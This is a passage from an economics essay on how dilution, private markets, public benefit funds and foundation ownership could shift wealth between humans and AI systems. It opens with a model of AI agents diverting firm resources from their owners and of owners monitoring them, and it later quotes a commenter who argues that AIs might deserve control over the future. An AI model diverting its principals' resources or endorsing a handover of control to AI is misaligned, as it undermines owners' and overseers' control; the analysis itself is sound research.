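This is weak discipline for owners to depend on. It works by cutting people's wages, and only on an agent that already cares about profit. An agent that cared only about its score would divert everything. Pinter asked leading AI models for plausible values of the parameters, and their central answers implied little diversion. Those answers give some reason to think the numbers are not absurd, but they are not measurements.

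Owners in Pinter's model usually do better when they can pay to check what their agents are doing. If every firm checks more, useful work increases, but wages then rise and make that work less profitable, which undoes part of the benefit. Firms gain more reliably if they all spend a little less on computing capacity and a little more on checking. No firm has an incentive to do this alone, because others would get most of the reduction in risk.

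In the model, diverted capacity lowers the return people earn on their capital, but it produces no AI-held wealth because the agents don't accumulate anything. A growth-minded AI manager of the kind Marris described would harm its shareholders less, because they would still own the bigger firm it built.

In Pinter's model, owners take the agent's goals as given and can't replace it. Real owners might have more options. In Marris's model, human managers limit growth because they fear losing their jobs in a takeover. An AI might not have that fear, so the threat of a takeover might not deter it, but new owners could still remove it without severance pay or a fight over its reputation. Owners could also repeat the windfall study as an experiment, by giving copies of the AI manager a simulated lawsuit victory and seeing how much they paid out. The test would be informative only if the AI behaved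 the same way when it suspected the money wasn't real, and someone would still need enough shareholder votes to replace an AI that failed.

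## How do new shares and new companies dilute existing owners?

New shares and new companies can both dilute an existing owner, even if she sells nothing. If her firm creates new shares and gives them to someone else, she owns a smaller part of the firm. Her part of the whole economy can also shrink while she keeps her full percentage of every firm she owns, because other people start firms in which she has no stake.

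### When a firm issues shares

Suppose a firm worth $1 billion has 100 million shares, worth $10 each. An investor owns 10 million of them, a 10 percent stake worth $100 million. The firm then sells 25 million new shares to outsiders at $10 each. This raises $250 million in cash, so the firm now has 125 million shares and is worth $1.25 billion. The investor's stake has dropped from 10 percent to 8 percent but is still worth $100 million.

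She loses money if the price is too low. At $6 a share, the same sale raises only $150 million. The firm is then worth $1,150 million, each share is worth $9.20, and her 8 percent is worth $92 million. Together, the old owners lose $80 million, which the buyers gain.

Some firms protect their owners by offering them the new shares first. If the investor buys her part of the discounted issue, she pays $15 million for 2.5 million shares and ends up with 12.5 million shares worth $115 million, which equals her original $100 million plus the $15 million she paid. But she needs $15 million to spare, and a shareholder who spends all her income won't have it. *Every Share Counts* (2025), by the stock index company MSCI, mentions this protection in a footnote. It also points out that even a fairly priced issue can hurt owners if the firm earns too little on the money it raises.

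Pay in shares is harder to judge because it transfers value unfairly only if the managers would have worked for less. If the firm gives its managers 25 million new shares, it is still worth $1,000 million, but each share is worth $8 and the investor's stake falls to $80 million. Paying the managers $200 million in cash would have reduced her stake by the same amount. Many large companies issue shares to their staff and buy back others at the same time. According to *Are Buybacks an Oasis or a Mirage?* (Brightman, 2015), five of the fifteen American companies that spent the most on buybacks in 2014 were also among the fifteen that reported issuing the most stock, largely because of employee stock options.

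### Funding rounds at AI companies

AI developers have sold large stakes to pay for computers. Dividing the money raised by the company's value after the round gives the fraction that the new investors received. For four rounds that OpenAI and Anthropic announced, the figures are:

| Round | Money raised | Value after the round | Part sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, March 2025 | $40 billion | $300 billion | 13.3% |
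| Anthropic, September 2025 | $13 billion | $183 billion | 7.1% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | $30 billion | $380 billion | 7.9% |
| OpenAI, March 2026 | $122 billion | $852 billion | 14.3% |

An investor who owned 1 percent of Anthropic before the 2025 round, and bought nothing more, had about 0.86 percent after the 2026 round. At the prices of the two rounds, her stake rose from $1.70 billion to about $3.25 billion. (This leaves out shares issued to employees, which would have diluted her further.)

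Rounds like these have also diluted Anthropic's founders, but the buyers were mostly funds and companies with human shareholders. Amazon, Nvidia and SoftBank, for example, supplied most of OpenAI's $122 billion round. Ownership moved from some people to others, so the human share of wealth didn't change.

### The two percent dilution

New companies also dilute an investor who owns a slice of the entire stock market. When a new company joins and makes up 2 percent of the market's value, she has to sell about 2 percent of each of her existing holdings in the market and buy shares in the new company to keep her percentage of the market from falling.

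Bernstein and Arnott (2003), in *Earnings Growth*, estimated how much dilution has mattered. After 1871, the American economy grew 3.45 percent a year in real terms, while share prices rose 2.48 percent. Nearly half of the rise in prices came from investors paying more for each dollar of earnings. Earnings and dividends per share grew about 2 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy. Total corporate profits had kept up with the economy since 1929, at 8 to 10 percent of output, so the difference must have gone to shares that did not exist before.

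They also compared the total value of American shares with an index of share prices. Issuing shares raises the total value but not the index. From the end of 1925 to the end of 2001, total value grew 5.49 times as much as prices, as if every original share had become 5.49 shares. That is a net increase in shares of 2.3 percent a year.

Data for 16 countries between 1900 and 2000 show a gap almost everywhere. All the figures are yearly averages after inflation:

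| | Economic growth | Growth in dividends per share | Gap | Return with dividends reinvested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3.3% | 0.6% | 2.7 points | 6.7% |
| Seven countries without heavy war damage | 3.0% | 0.7% | 2.3 points | 6.4% |
| Nine countries with heavy war damage | 2.7% | −1.4% | 4.1 points | 4.0% |

Bernstein and Arnott attribute the larger gap in the damaged countries to rebuilding, which required firms to raise a great deal of new capital. They suggest that very fast technological change could have a similar effect, because it makes old factories worthless "as surely as bombs and bullets".

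The last column of the table suggests that the gap need not shrink the human share if people reinvest their dividends. An American family that spent every dividend saw its income from shares rise by about 80 percent over the century, while the economy grew 26-fold, so its income fell by 93 percent relative to the economy. A family that reinvested every dividend, and paid no taxes or fees, multiplied its wealth by about 650. Both held the same shares and faced the same dilution, so the difference came entirely from spending. The return on shares was slightly below economic growth in Italy, equal to it in Japan, and above it in the other 14 countries.

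### How large is net issuance now?

Later researchers disagree about whether new shares are still diluting American shareholders. Brightman, writing for Arnott's firm, put net dilution at 1.8 percent in 2014, close to the 1.7 percent average since 1935. But *Net Buybacks and the Seven Dwarfs* (L'Her, Masmoudi and Krishnamoorthy, 2018) found that companies in some markets bought back more shares than they issued. The United States was one of 11 markets with such net buybacks among the 43 studied from 1997 to 2017, according to a summary in *Economic Growth = High Returns?* (Davis, 2018). Across all 43, sales per share grew on average 1.7 percentage points a year more slowly than the economy, which L'Her and his coauthors attribute to net issuance. MSCI also reports net buybacks in the United States between 2002 and 2025, but persistent dilution in China, Saudi Arabia and Qatar.

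Much of the disagreement is about which new shares to count. American companies spent $696 billion on buybacks in 2014. Their cash flow statements show that they issued $257 billion of stock, which would mean large net buybacks. Brightman instead calculated new shares from changes in each company's total value and share price, and got $1.2 trillion, which means large net issuance. The difference is mostly shares that companies used to pay for takeovers, which cash flow statements leave out because no cash changes hands. Brightman concedes that his figure is too high for the market as a whole. Its largest item is $118.5 billion of shares that the pipeline company Kinder Morgan issued to replace the shares of its own subsidiaries. Facebook's purchase of WhatsApp did add shares to the market, because WhatsApp had been private. Facebook's shareholders ended up with a smaller percentage of a company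 that now included WhatsApp.

Buybacks have grown since then. *The Impact of U.S. Stock Buybacks* (Haghani and White, 2025) cites an estimate of $1.2 trillion for 2025, far more than companies issued through public offerings and employee options. That comparison again leaves out shares issued to pay for takeovers.

The gap persists over the long run even when buybacks are counted. Straehl and Ibbotson (2017), in *The Long-Run Drivers of Stock Returns*, added buybacks to dividends for 1871 to 2014. Total payouts grew in line with the economy, but payouts per share grew only in line with productivity. Since the economy grows through extra workers as well as productivity, this suggests that part of the two-point gap is population growth. Bernstein and Arnott's figures support this, because the American gap shrinks from 2.7 points to 1.4 when they measure economic growth per person.

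### Displacement risk

New firms can also take business from old ones. Gârleanu, Panageas and Kogan (2012), in *Displacement risk and asset returns*, model an economy in which innovation reduces the profits of existing firms and makes older workers' skills less valuable. The gains go largely to younger people. Older people can't insure against the risk of losing out, called displacement risk, because they can't make contracts with the next generation of innovators. The paper finds differences in consumption between generations of households that support the model.

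*Drifting apart*, a 2015 paper by Gârleanu, Panageas and colleagues (2015), has a simpler version. Let u be the displacement in a given year, roughly the fraction of output that new firms take. Then

growth in dividends from existing firms = growth in total output − u.

In an ordinary year, output might grow by 3 percent and u might be 2 percent, so the old firms' dividends grow by 1 percent. If a new technology raises growth to 6 percent but u to 8 percent, the old firms' dividends fall by 2 percent even though output is growing faster. In the model, a few lucky people receive the valuable new firms, and nobody can sell a claim in advance on a firm they might found. Most households therefore lose a little, while a few people gain a great deal.

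The 2015 paper tests this by tracking the gap between growth in total American dividends and growth in dividends per share, which was again about 2 percentage points a year. The stock market tended to do badly when displacement was unexpectedly high. Shares that did well at such times earned about 3.5 percentage points a year less on average than those that did worst, as one would expect if investors value them as insurance. The paper estimates that about a third of the equity premium, the extra return on shares over safe assets, was compensation for displacement risk between 1966 and 2012. Some of the underlying estimates are imprecise.

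If that is right, owners of old firms have already received some compensation for the risk of displacement through higher average returns. But a long calm period of high returns would be poor evidence of safety, because investors earn the premium for bearing the bad years. The worst of those years could come if AI firms displaced everyone else at once.

### Millidge's four steps

Beren Millidge applies these ideas to a world where people own all the capital when advanced AI arrives and everyone remains peaceful. Millidge still expects the human share to shrink, for reasons that build on one another.

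First, the important forms of capital would change. Before the Industrial Revolution, most wealth was farmland, but once it began, the highest returns came from factories, railways and canals. The next forms might be computing power, AI systems or things nobody has thought of yet. People who own most of the capital today wouldn't necessarily own much of it later.

Millidge argues that nobody can avoid this dilution by buying a little of everything. Growth in an economic revolution is concentrated in a few sectors and mostly in new firms, while stock indexes hold established ones. Ordinary investors have little access to private companies, and some of the best new firms need hardly any outside money. For example, an early industrialist could borrow enough to build one mill and use its profits to build more.

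Even if people controlled all the capital and rented it out, they would charge too little for some of it. Suppose every plot of land rents for $100 a year because that is what farmers can pay, but a mill owner could afford $300. A landlord who knew this and had no competitors would charge the mill owner $300. But landlords understand farming and not mills, so the mill owner pays $100 and keeps the other $200, which starts an independent fortune. To prevent all such losses, owners would have to know exactly what each tenant could pay, and they are least likely to know this during a period of rapid invention.

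Dilution compounds. If 1 percent of value goes to newcomers in each round of growth, the original owners keep a fraction 0.99ⁿ after n rounds, which is half after about 69 rounds and a tenth after about 229. Millidge adds that faster growth shortens each round. If a round is the time the economy takes to double, 69 rounds last about 1,600 years at 3 percent growth, 180 years at 30 percent and 69 years at 100 percent.

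### How much has to leak?

A 1 percent leak therefore does the original owners little harm. After 69 doublings, the economy would be about 600 billion billion times its original size, and they would still own half of it.

The decline is slower still if the leak applies only to new value, because the capital that people already own doesn't leak. Suppose that everyone reinvests everything, newcomers receive a fraction ℓ of all new value, and existing holders divide the rest in proportion to what they own. When the economy is m times its original size, the original owners hold a share of

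m^(−ℓ).

| Newcomers' part of new value | Doublings until the original owners' share halves | Years at 3% growth | Years at 30% growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 2,345 | 264 |
| 10% | 10 | 235 | 26 |
| 25% | 4 | 94 | 11 |
| 50% | 2 | 47 | 5 |

Millidge's conclusion holds only if the leak is nearer the bottom of the table. Millidge thinks incumbents usually get less than half of new value, but offers no measurement. The leak is only what founders, employees and lucky buyers receive beyond what they put in. Many of the new shares went to investors who paid for them, and selling a share at a fair price takes nothing from existing owners. Dilution of two percent a year is about 60 percent of 3.3 percent growth, so the leak must be smaller than that.

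The table also assumes that nobody consumes anything. In the twentieth century, the wealth of an American who reinvested all her dividends outgrew the economy despite every leak, partly because so many other owners were spending theirs. That advantage would disappear if owners who consume nothing came to hold most wealth. The average return on capital would then roughly equal the growth rate, and an owner who lost even a little to newcomers would fall behind the economy.

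Millidge's historical example is the landed aristocracy, which entered the Industrial Revolution with most of the capital and much of the political power but lost its dominance within one or two centuries. Where revolutions or land reforms took their estates, the decline had little to do with dilution. Britain is a fairer test. By Piketty's figures, farmland made up more than half of British wealth in 1700 and makes up very little now, which supports Millidge's first step. But many aristocrats spent their rents, and family settlements often prevented them from selling land to buy anything else. The decline was also slow. The historian W. D. Rubinstein found that landowners made up more than half of the richest people in Britain until about 1880. The example shows that owners of an old form of capital can fall behind, but not how much of the fall came from leaks.

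### Who would receive the leak?

People can own part of the new firms if they invest early enough. Suppose investors put $20 million into a start-up for 20 percent of it. The company is then worth $100 million, and the founders hold $80 million for their idea and their work. Even investors who funded every start-up in the world would not own the founders' shares. The size of those shares depends on whether founders or capital are scarcer. Millidge argues in a footnote that early industrialists got good terms because few people could run a mill and many had land to rent. By the same reasoning, AI founders might get bad terms, because a good one could be copied thousands of times. The copies would compete for the same money, and most of the gain would go to whoever supplied the capital.

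An AI founder might also have an owner. One commenter on Millidge's essay imagined an industrial revolution in which aristocrats owned some percentage of the capital and the same percentage of industrialists and workers were devoted to making them richer. The commenter argued that people would probably keep most of the capital if they can build AI systems that reliably serve their owners. When such a system founds a company, as Trammell and Patel expect, the system's owner gets the $80 million.

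Dilution adds to AI-held wealth only if an AI system can keep what it receives, either legally or because nobody can take it back. So far, the new owners who diluted old ones have been people: founders, employees, immigrants and the young. A century of two percent dilution therefore did nothing to make AI wealth grow faster than human wealth. It shows that ownership can change hands quickly without theft or revolution, but this would reduce the human share of wealth only if the new owners were AI systems.

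### Would a peaceful decline be bad?

Millidge expects a relative loss, not an absolute one, and thinks nearly everyone might live better than today's billionaires. But people would lose control over the future, which Millidge proposes to prevent by not allowing AI populations that can copy themselves, trade and support themselves independently.

Another commenter agreed that the decline was probably inevitable but doubted that it was bad. The commenter argued that loyalty to the human species makes it look like a loss, but that advanced AIs might deserve a say in the future as much as our children do. The commenter compared people today to eighteenth-century aristocrats, who could have tried to stop industry to protect their class. Many instead profited from it as individuals, and some became industrialists. People could likewise profit from AI, or even join it by uploading their minds to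 computers.

Someone replied that this was "advance capitulation to whoever takes over" and asked whether the commenter would mind handing over all their possessions. Another commenter pointed out that people may care morally about AIs without the AIs caring morally about them.

The comparison with children applies only to AIs that have interests of their own. A company that reinvests its profit by a fixed rule could take over just as much of the economy without making anyone better off.

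## Can ordinary savers own the fastest-growing companies?

Most people can buy a company's shares only after it lists on a stock exchange, and far fewer American companies are listed now than in the 1990s. *Are there too Few Publicly Listed Firms in the US?* (Doidge, Karolyi and colleagues, 2025) reports 8,025 in 1996, 4,102 in 2012 and 4,315 in 2023. The Washington Examiner's *Make IPOs great again* uses a different count and gives about 7,800 in 1997 and about 4,700 today. In 2023, other developed countries had almost twice as many listed companies relative to population as the United States.

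The companies that remain listed are much bigger. After inflation, the total value of listed American companies roughly tripled between 1996 and 2023, from $16.5 trillion to $49 trillion. Savers can therefore still invest in most corporate wealth, though in far fewer companies.

### Why fewer companies list

In *The U.S. listing gap*, Doidge, Karolyi and Stulz (2017) compared the United States with other countries and attributed 46 percent of the American shortfall in listed companies to unusually frequent departures from the exchange and 54 percent to unusually few new listings.

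Mergers and acquisitions accounted for 61 percent of the 8,620 departures from the stock market since the peak that Doidge, Kahle and colleagues examined in *Eclipse of the Public Corporation or Eclipse of the Public Markets?* (2018). Poor performance accounted for 36 percent and voluntary exits for 3 percent. When one listed company buys another, an investor who owns the whole market still owns both businesses. She loses access only when the buyer is private, such as a buyout fund. Private acquisition vehicles have made more than a fifth of the purchases in almost every year since 2003.

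New listings fell from about 684 a year in the late 1990s to 179 a year between 2009 and 2016. One reason is that companies no longer need the stock market to grow. A 1996 law made it easier for private companies to raise money from many investors, and private funding increased afterwards.

Another reason is the growing importance of intangible assets, such as software, research and trained staff. If a company spends $1 million on a machine, its accounts show an asset, but if it spends the money on research, they show only lower profit. Outsiders may then value the company too low, and it can't correct them without revealing its discoveries to competitors. It can, however, let a few large private investors examine the research in confidence.

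The Daily Upside reports that researchers at Columbia Business School traced only 7.3 percent of the decline in new listings to regulatory costs, though executives often blame regulation. A 2012 law meant to revive listings had no lasting effect on the shortfall. In May 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American market regulator, proposed new rules to bring companies back to public markets. Lehot and Daugherty (2026), in *How to make IPOs great again*, support the proposals but think they don't go far enough. If the Columbia estimate is right, cheaper compliance alone won't reverse most of the decline.

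### Has private ownership really doubled?

Trammell and Patel write that private firms' share of American corporate capital rose from 8 percent in 2000 to 19 percent today. A note to their essay says they compared the value of private nonfinancial companies' equity with the assets of nonfinancial corporations. The equity figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Closely Held Corporate Equities; Liability (Excluding Ereits), Level*, which shows $1.46 trillion in 2000 and $10.40 trillion in 2024. The percentages match if the asset figures come from the Federal Reserve's *Nonfinancial Corporate Business; Total Assets at Historical Cost, Level*, which shows $18.71 trillion in 2000 and $53.52 trillion in 2024. Dividing equity by assets gives 7.8 and 19.4 percent.

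This ratio is misleading because it compares shares at market prices with assets at the prices companies originally paid. A stock market boom raises the ratio even if no company goes private. By the same measure, listed companies' part rose from 63 percent to 97 percent, so the two parts now add up to well over 100 percent.

It makes more sense to divide the value of private companies' shares by the value of all shares. By that measure, Federal Reserve estimates for private companies and Federal Reserve totals for all nonfinancial companies give these shares:

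| Year | Private companies' part of all share value |
|---|---|
| 2000 | 11.2% |
| 2006 | 16.2% |
| 2016 | 19.8% |
| 2024 | 17.4% |
| 2025 | 16.2% |

Private ownership did grow after 2000, but its part was no larger in 2025 than in 2006.

Most of these private companies are also unlike AI start-ups. S corporations account for about three quarters of the value of all private American corporations, according to the Federal Reserve. They can have at most 100 shareholders and only one class of shares, so they can't make the usual venture capital deal, which gives investors shares with special rights.

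However, the official figures may miss much of the value of start-ups. Private shares have no market price, so the Federal Reserve has to estimate one. *Corporate Equities by Issuer in the Financial Accounts of the United States* (Ogden, Thomas and Warusawitharana, 2016) explains the method for private companies other than S corporations. The Federal Reserve multiplies the revenue of the largest ones by the ratio of market value to revenue at similar listed companies, then takes off 25 percent because private shares are hard to sell. This method gives little weight to a company whose value depends on future revenue. The Federal Reserve's estimate for all private companies other than S corporations was $3.57 trillion in mid-2026. Investors had recently valued OpenAI and Anthropic alone at $1.8 trillion, about half that amount.

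### Why more companies might stay private

Trammell and Patel expect intangible assets to make up an even larger share of companies' value, which would favor investors who can afford to examine them privately. They add that companies go public partly to reach a bigger pool of money. If a few people owned nearly all wealth, most companies wouldn't pay the costs of going public to get "everyone else's nickels".

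Trammell and Patel also explain why their forecast might be wrong. AI could make intangible assets easier to price, or make it cheaper to pool many small investors' savings in one large fund. For example, an AI system might inspect a company's research and report only its estimated value, so that outsiders could price the shares without learning the company's secrets. Both sides would have to trust the system, and the company could still prefer to have few shareholders. They think AI might narrow the gap between rich and poor investors' returns but probably won't close it.

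### What happened in 2026

In their essay, Trammell and Patel gave xAI as an example of a company that the sultan of Oman could invest in but an ordinary retirement saver couldn't. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026 and went public in June, raising $75 billion. On June 1, Anthropic filed confidentially for its own listing, and its shares began trading in November.

Anthropic's listing doesn't fit the theory that companies rich in intangible assets stay private until they care more about paying shareholders than about raising money. The company had no plans to pay dividends and needed enormous sums for computing power, which is far more tangible than most software companies' investments. But private investors had supplied $65 billion in May, not much less than the $81.3 billion raised in the public offering, so private markets could evidently still fund very large companies.

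Most of Anthropic's value already existed by the time the public could buy shares. Associated Press' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the offering price valued the company at $1.5 trillion, or about $1.42 trillion without the new money. Investors had put in $108 billion over the last three private rounds, so nearly all the rest was gains or earlier investment.

The first buyers on the open market paid more than the offering price. Trading began at $111.50 a share (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut*) and ended the day just above $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). The table shows what $1,000 invested at different times was worth at the end of that day.

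| When the investor bought | Anthropic's value at the time | Worth at first day's close |
|---|---|---|
| Private round, September 2025 | $183 billion | about $7,800 |
| Private round, February 2026 | $380 billion | about $4,100 |
| Private round, May 2026 | $965 billion | about $1,700 |
| Public offering, November 2026 | $1.5 trillion | about $1,170 |
| First trade on the exchange | over $2 trillion | about $870 |

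The private-round figures account for money raised later but not for shares issued to employees, so they are somewhat too high. They also describe a company that succeeded. Private investors put money into many companies that fail, and a fair comparison would include those losses.

Few people could have bought at the earlier prices, because private companies choose their shareholders. In May, Anthropic warned investors that transfers of its shares without board approval were void, Caproasia reports. *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (Revell, 2026) reports that the company set aside up to 20 percent of the shares in its public offering for individual investors. Those shares were worth at most $16 billion, or about 1 percent of the company.

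### Owning a private company indirectly

Some ordinary savers already owned a little of Anthropic without choosing to. Amazon and Google held shares in it, so anyone with an American index fund indirectly owned some too. Its private investors also included the fund managers Fidelity and T. Rowe Price, and the Ontario Teachers' Pension Plan.

These routes give savers much less than a direct investment would. If a fund has 1 percent of its money in a start-up whose value rises sevenfold, the fund gains only 6 percent. A pension plan that pays a fixed benefit may use the gain to add to its reserves or lower contributions, so its members don't necessarily get bigger pensions.

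Many people have no savings to invest. Trammell and Patel report that 42 percent of Americans owned no shares in 2022, even through funds. In 2023, the richest tenth of American households owned 93 percent of the listed shares that households held, and the poorer half owned 1 percent. Even if every AI company went public on the day it was founded, most of the gains would still go to people who were already rich.

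### Giving the public a stake

Governments could give people capital instead of waiting for them to buy it. Trammell and Ho (2026), in *Controlling the capital after AGI*, a June essay for the research group Epoch AI, rank proposals by how much control people would have over the capital that supports them:

- **Philanthropy** gives people no control. They depend on the owners' continued generosity.
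- **A universal basic income** is a regular cash payment to everyone. People can influence companies only by voting for governments that tax and regulate them.
- **A sovereign wealth fund** is an investment fund that a government owns. It receives dividends even if a company moves abroad, and the government can vote as a shareholder. Alaska's fund pays residents cash, while Norway's helps to pay for public services.
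- **Universal basic capital** gives each citizen shares of their own, perhaps with limits on selling them.
- **Capital with kill switches** would also let citizens shut down particular machines, much as workers can strike.

Trammell and Ho see a case for giving people cash, which they could use to buy shares if they wanted. But some people might save too little, and concentrated ownership could threaten everyone's political freedom. A sovereign fund would also be large enough to invest in private companies that small savers can't buy into. Zawya reports that Qatar's fund invested in Anthropic in all three private rounds from September 2025.

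The choice also affects the human share of wealth because, as with the yearly levy, money paid to people adds to their wealth only if they save it. Shares they can't sell meet that condition. So does a sovereign fund that reinvests its returns, as long as the government that controls it remains accountable to its citizens.

Companies can give shares away too. According to Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), the company committed 5 percent of its shares to a new Public Benefit Fund on October 18, subject to shareholder approval. The board may add another 2 percent for every 50 percent increase in the company's value above a set baseline. At the offering price, the first 5 percent was worth about $70 billion, or roughly $200 per American.

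The terms leave a lot open. If the company's value rose to ten times the baseline, the total commitment could reach 15 percent or 41 percent, depending on how the increases are counted. The board could make five additions if each increase compounded on the last, or 18 if each were half the original baseline. It doesn't have to make any.

The fund might give to charities or directly pay particular groups, such as workers who lose their jobs to AI. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Proposes Putting 5% of Shares Into Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reported on October 26 that the fund's recipients and governance were undecided. Anthropic owns the whole fund, so until the fund gives something away, its value still belongs indirectly to Anthropic's shareholders. The public has no right to any of it, which puts the plan closest to philanthropy in Trammell and Ho's ranking.

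### Which owners get the better returns?

Unequal access to private companies makes some people richer than others. Suppose a favored group starts with 10 percent of all wealth and earns 15 percent a year, everyone else earns 7 percent, and nobody spends anything. With continuous compounding, the favored group owns 55 percent after 30 years. Humans still own everything if the group consists of venture capitalists and their families, but the human share falls from 90 percent to 45 percent if it consists of AI-run companies without human owners.

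So far, the investors allowed in early have been people, or institutions such as pension funds that hold money for people. Making everyone else wait to invest therefore hasn't reduced humans' share of wealth.

Private markets could still help AI-held wealth pull ahead later, because a private company can refuse to sell shares to a person, which a listed company can't easily do. If AI systems came to control large amounts of capital, they could fund one another's companies and never offer people a share. Trammell and Patel's point about nickels would then apply to all human savings, since companies that could raise plenty of capital from AI systems would have little reason to pay for a listing.

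## How do companies owned by foundations behave?

A foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg since the nineteenth century, and similar foundations control many large companies in northern Europe. Foundations have no personal consumption, so the record of these companies offers a direct test of the claim that firms without consuming owners outgrow the rest.

### How a foundation owns a company

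The founder of a company gives shares to a foundation and can't take them back. The foundation is a legal person with its own assets but no shareholders or members. Thomsen and Kavadis (2022) call such foundations "independent self-governing entities without owners". A charter states the foundation's purpose, which is usually to keep the company going and give surplus money to good causes. A board runs the foundation, often chooses its own new members, and answers to a public supervisor.

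The company pays dividends to the foundation as it would to any shareholder. The foundation can reinvest the money or give it away, but nobody can demand any of it. A cancer researcher, for example, can apply for a grant but has no right to one. Some of the money can still fund private spending, because Danish foundations may make payments to the founder's adult children and later descendants.

Three well-known companies had roughly these arrangements in 2025:

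| Company | Foundation | Part of the shares | Part of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk (medicines) | Novo Nordisk Foundation | 28% | 77% |
| Carlsberg (beer) | Carlsberg Foundation | about 30% | about 75% |
| Bosch (car parts and machinery) | Robert Bosch Stiftung | 94% | none |

The two Danish foundations hold shares that each carry ten times as many votes as the shares the public can buy. The Novo Nordisk Foundation's board chooses most of its own members, and employees elect others. The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences and Letters elects the Carlsberg Foundation's directors from its own membership, so professors control the brewing company. At Bosch, a separate trust with almost no capital holds 93 percent of the votes.

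Some of these companies pay out much of their profit. Novo Nordisk earned about DKK 101 billion in 2024 and paid out about 70 percent of it, declaring half as dividends and spending another DKK 20 billion on buybacks. Carlsberg aims to pay about half its profit in dividends. Both have many shareholders besides their foundations, and those shareholders want cash. Bosch has very few other shareholders and keeps far more of its profit. Its foundation has given away a little over €2 billion since 1964, while the company's sales are about €90 billion a year. Bosch is the closest of the three to the firm Pueyo had in mind.

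The Novo Nordisk Foundation spends little of its wealth. In 2024 it awarded about €1.4 billion in grants, or 1 percent of the €142 billion in assets that its holding company had at the end of that year, before Novo Nordisk's shares lost almost half their value in 2025. If people earned the same return as the foundation and spent 3 percent of their wealth a year, the foundation's wealth would grow 2 percentage points faster than theirs, even though Novo Nordisk pays out most of its profit.

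### Do these companies outgrow others?

In *Foundation ownership and financial performance* (2002; journal version 2004), Thomsen and Rose asked whether companies need owners. Standard theory implied that they do, because foundation directors don't get richer when the company does well, and no raider can buy the company when it does badly.

Thomsen and Rose compared 20 companies that foundations controlled with 151 others on the Copenhagen Stock Exchange from 1996 to 1999. The foundation-controlled companies earned 1 to 1.6 percentage points more on their assets and had slightly lower share returns, but both differences could easily have been chance. Investors seemed to value the foundation-controlled companies more highly, as measured by Tobin's q, which is the market value of a company's shares plus its debt, divided by its total assets. Their q was about 1.5 higher than other companies',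 against an average of 1.4, but the difference was only weakly significant because there were so few of them.

Similar share returns are poor evidence that foundation ownership makes no difference. As Thomsen and Rose acknowledge, an efficient market would have priced in any effect of such ownership before 1996, so later buyers would have earned a normal return whether or not it mattered. The study also used growth only as a control variable, so it didn't test whether foundation-owned companies grow faster.

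*The Performance of Danish Foundation-Owned Companies* (Børsting, Kühn and colleagues, 2014) compared growth using 14,773 yearly observations of Danish companies between 2000 and 2012, of which 1,010 came from foundation-owned companies.

| Yearly average | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Sales growth | 4.8% | 6.7% |
| Return on assets | 1.9% | 3.0% |
| Debt per krone of equity | 1.7 | 2.9 |

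At those growth rates, a foundation-owned company that started at the same size as a rival would be half the rival's size after about 39 years. Adjusting for size, debt, industry and year widened the gap in growth to 3.2 percentage points.

Returns differed by company size, which the averages don't show. Large foundation-owned companies earned more on their assets than other large companies (5.0 percent compared with 3.6), while small ones earned less than other small companies (0.6 percent compared with 2.9). Sales also grew more slowly at large foundation-owned companies than at other large companies, by 7.1 percent compared with 9.2. But in an adjusted comparison that looked at large foundation-owned companies separately, the gap shrank to 0.3 percentage points, too small to distinguish from zero.

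Evidence from other countries is more favorable, at least for companies listed on stock exchanges. *Foundation Ownership and Financial Performance* (Schröder and Thomsen, 2025) studied 296 such companies in more than 40 countries from 2001 to 2020, 97 of them foundation-owned. The foundation-owned companies earned 2.4 to 2.8 percentage points more on their assets than similar companies. They also invested more each year, by 1.1 percent of assets, against an average of 7.6 percent.

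Foundation-owned companies didn't seem to waste money on acquisitions either. Over the seven days around a takeover announcement, their shares beat the market by 1.2 percent on average, compared with 0.9 percent for other buyers. Schröder and Thomsen suggest that these companies buy only when a deal clearly pays, because issuing shares would dilute the foundation's control and paying cash would use up reserves.

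None of these studies found that foundation-owned companies grow faster, and the earlier work that Børsting and colleagues review found either no difference or slower growth. This counts against the simple version of Pueyo's claim, since removing an owner who consumes the profits did not produce faster growth. It doesn't refute the version in which the winning firm retains everything, because foundation-owned companies like Novo Nordisk pay out a great deal. Their boards also aim mainly to preserve the company, whereas AI managers that wanted growth might use the same legal form differently.

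### Longer lives and donated companies

Foundation-owned companies last longer than others. *Industrial Foundations as Longterm Owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of them with other Danish companies. It estimated that 30 percent of the foundation-owned companies and 10 percent of the others survived beyond age 40. After adjusting for differences such as size, it found that the share of assets financed with equity instead of debt was 11 percentage points higher in foundation-owned companies. Low debt and long life fit Dutta and Radner's model of firms that hold back cash.

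Foundation-owned companies survive longer partly because founders typically donate a company some 30 years after starting it, so one that fails in its fifth year never has a chance to become foundation-owned. Comparing only companies that reached age 30 removes this distortion, and about 70 percent of the foundation-owned ones still reached 60, compared with 20 percent of the rest.

But founders also tend to donate healthy companies, and starting the count at 30 doesn't correct for that. The study also counts a company as gone if another company absorbs it, even if its owners got an excellent price. A foundation whose charter forbids a sale will therefore look like a successful owner by this measure, even if its company is ordinary. Family firms, whose owners are also reluctant to sell, were not significantly more likely to disappear than foundation-owned ones.

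Schröder and Thomsen doubt that founders' choices explain the higher profits in their data. The foundations had held their stakes for 44 years on average, and few founders could have predicted profits that far ahead. Companies whose foundations were more than 45 years old also did better than those with younger foundations. But a company that did badly under a foundation in the 1960s might well have closed or left the stock exchange before the data began in 2001, so the older group may do better because its failures are missing.

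Foundations helped to pay for much of this research. Nine foundations contributed to the project behind the survival study, as Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues disclosed in *Corrigendum* (2019), and the Carlsberg and Novo Nordisk foundations supported the two other recent studies. The researchers did publish unflattering results, including slow growth and low profits at small companies, but independent replication would be valuable.

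### Why most companies have other owners

Børsting and colleagues estimate that foundation-owned companies account for 5 to 10 percent of Denmark's economic activity and most of the value of its stock market. According to Invest in Denmark's *Industrial Foundations*, Danish industrial foundations gave DKK 18.1 billion to charitable purposes in 2023, more than half of it to research and innovation.

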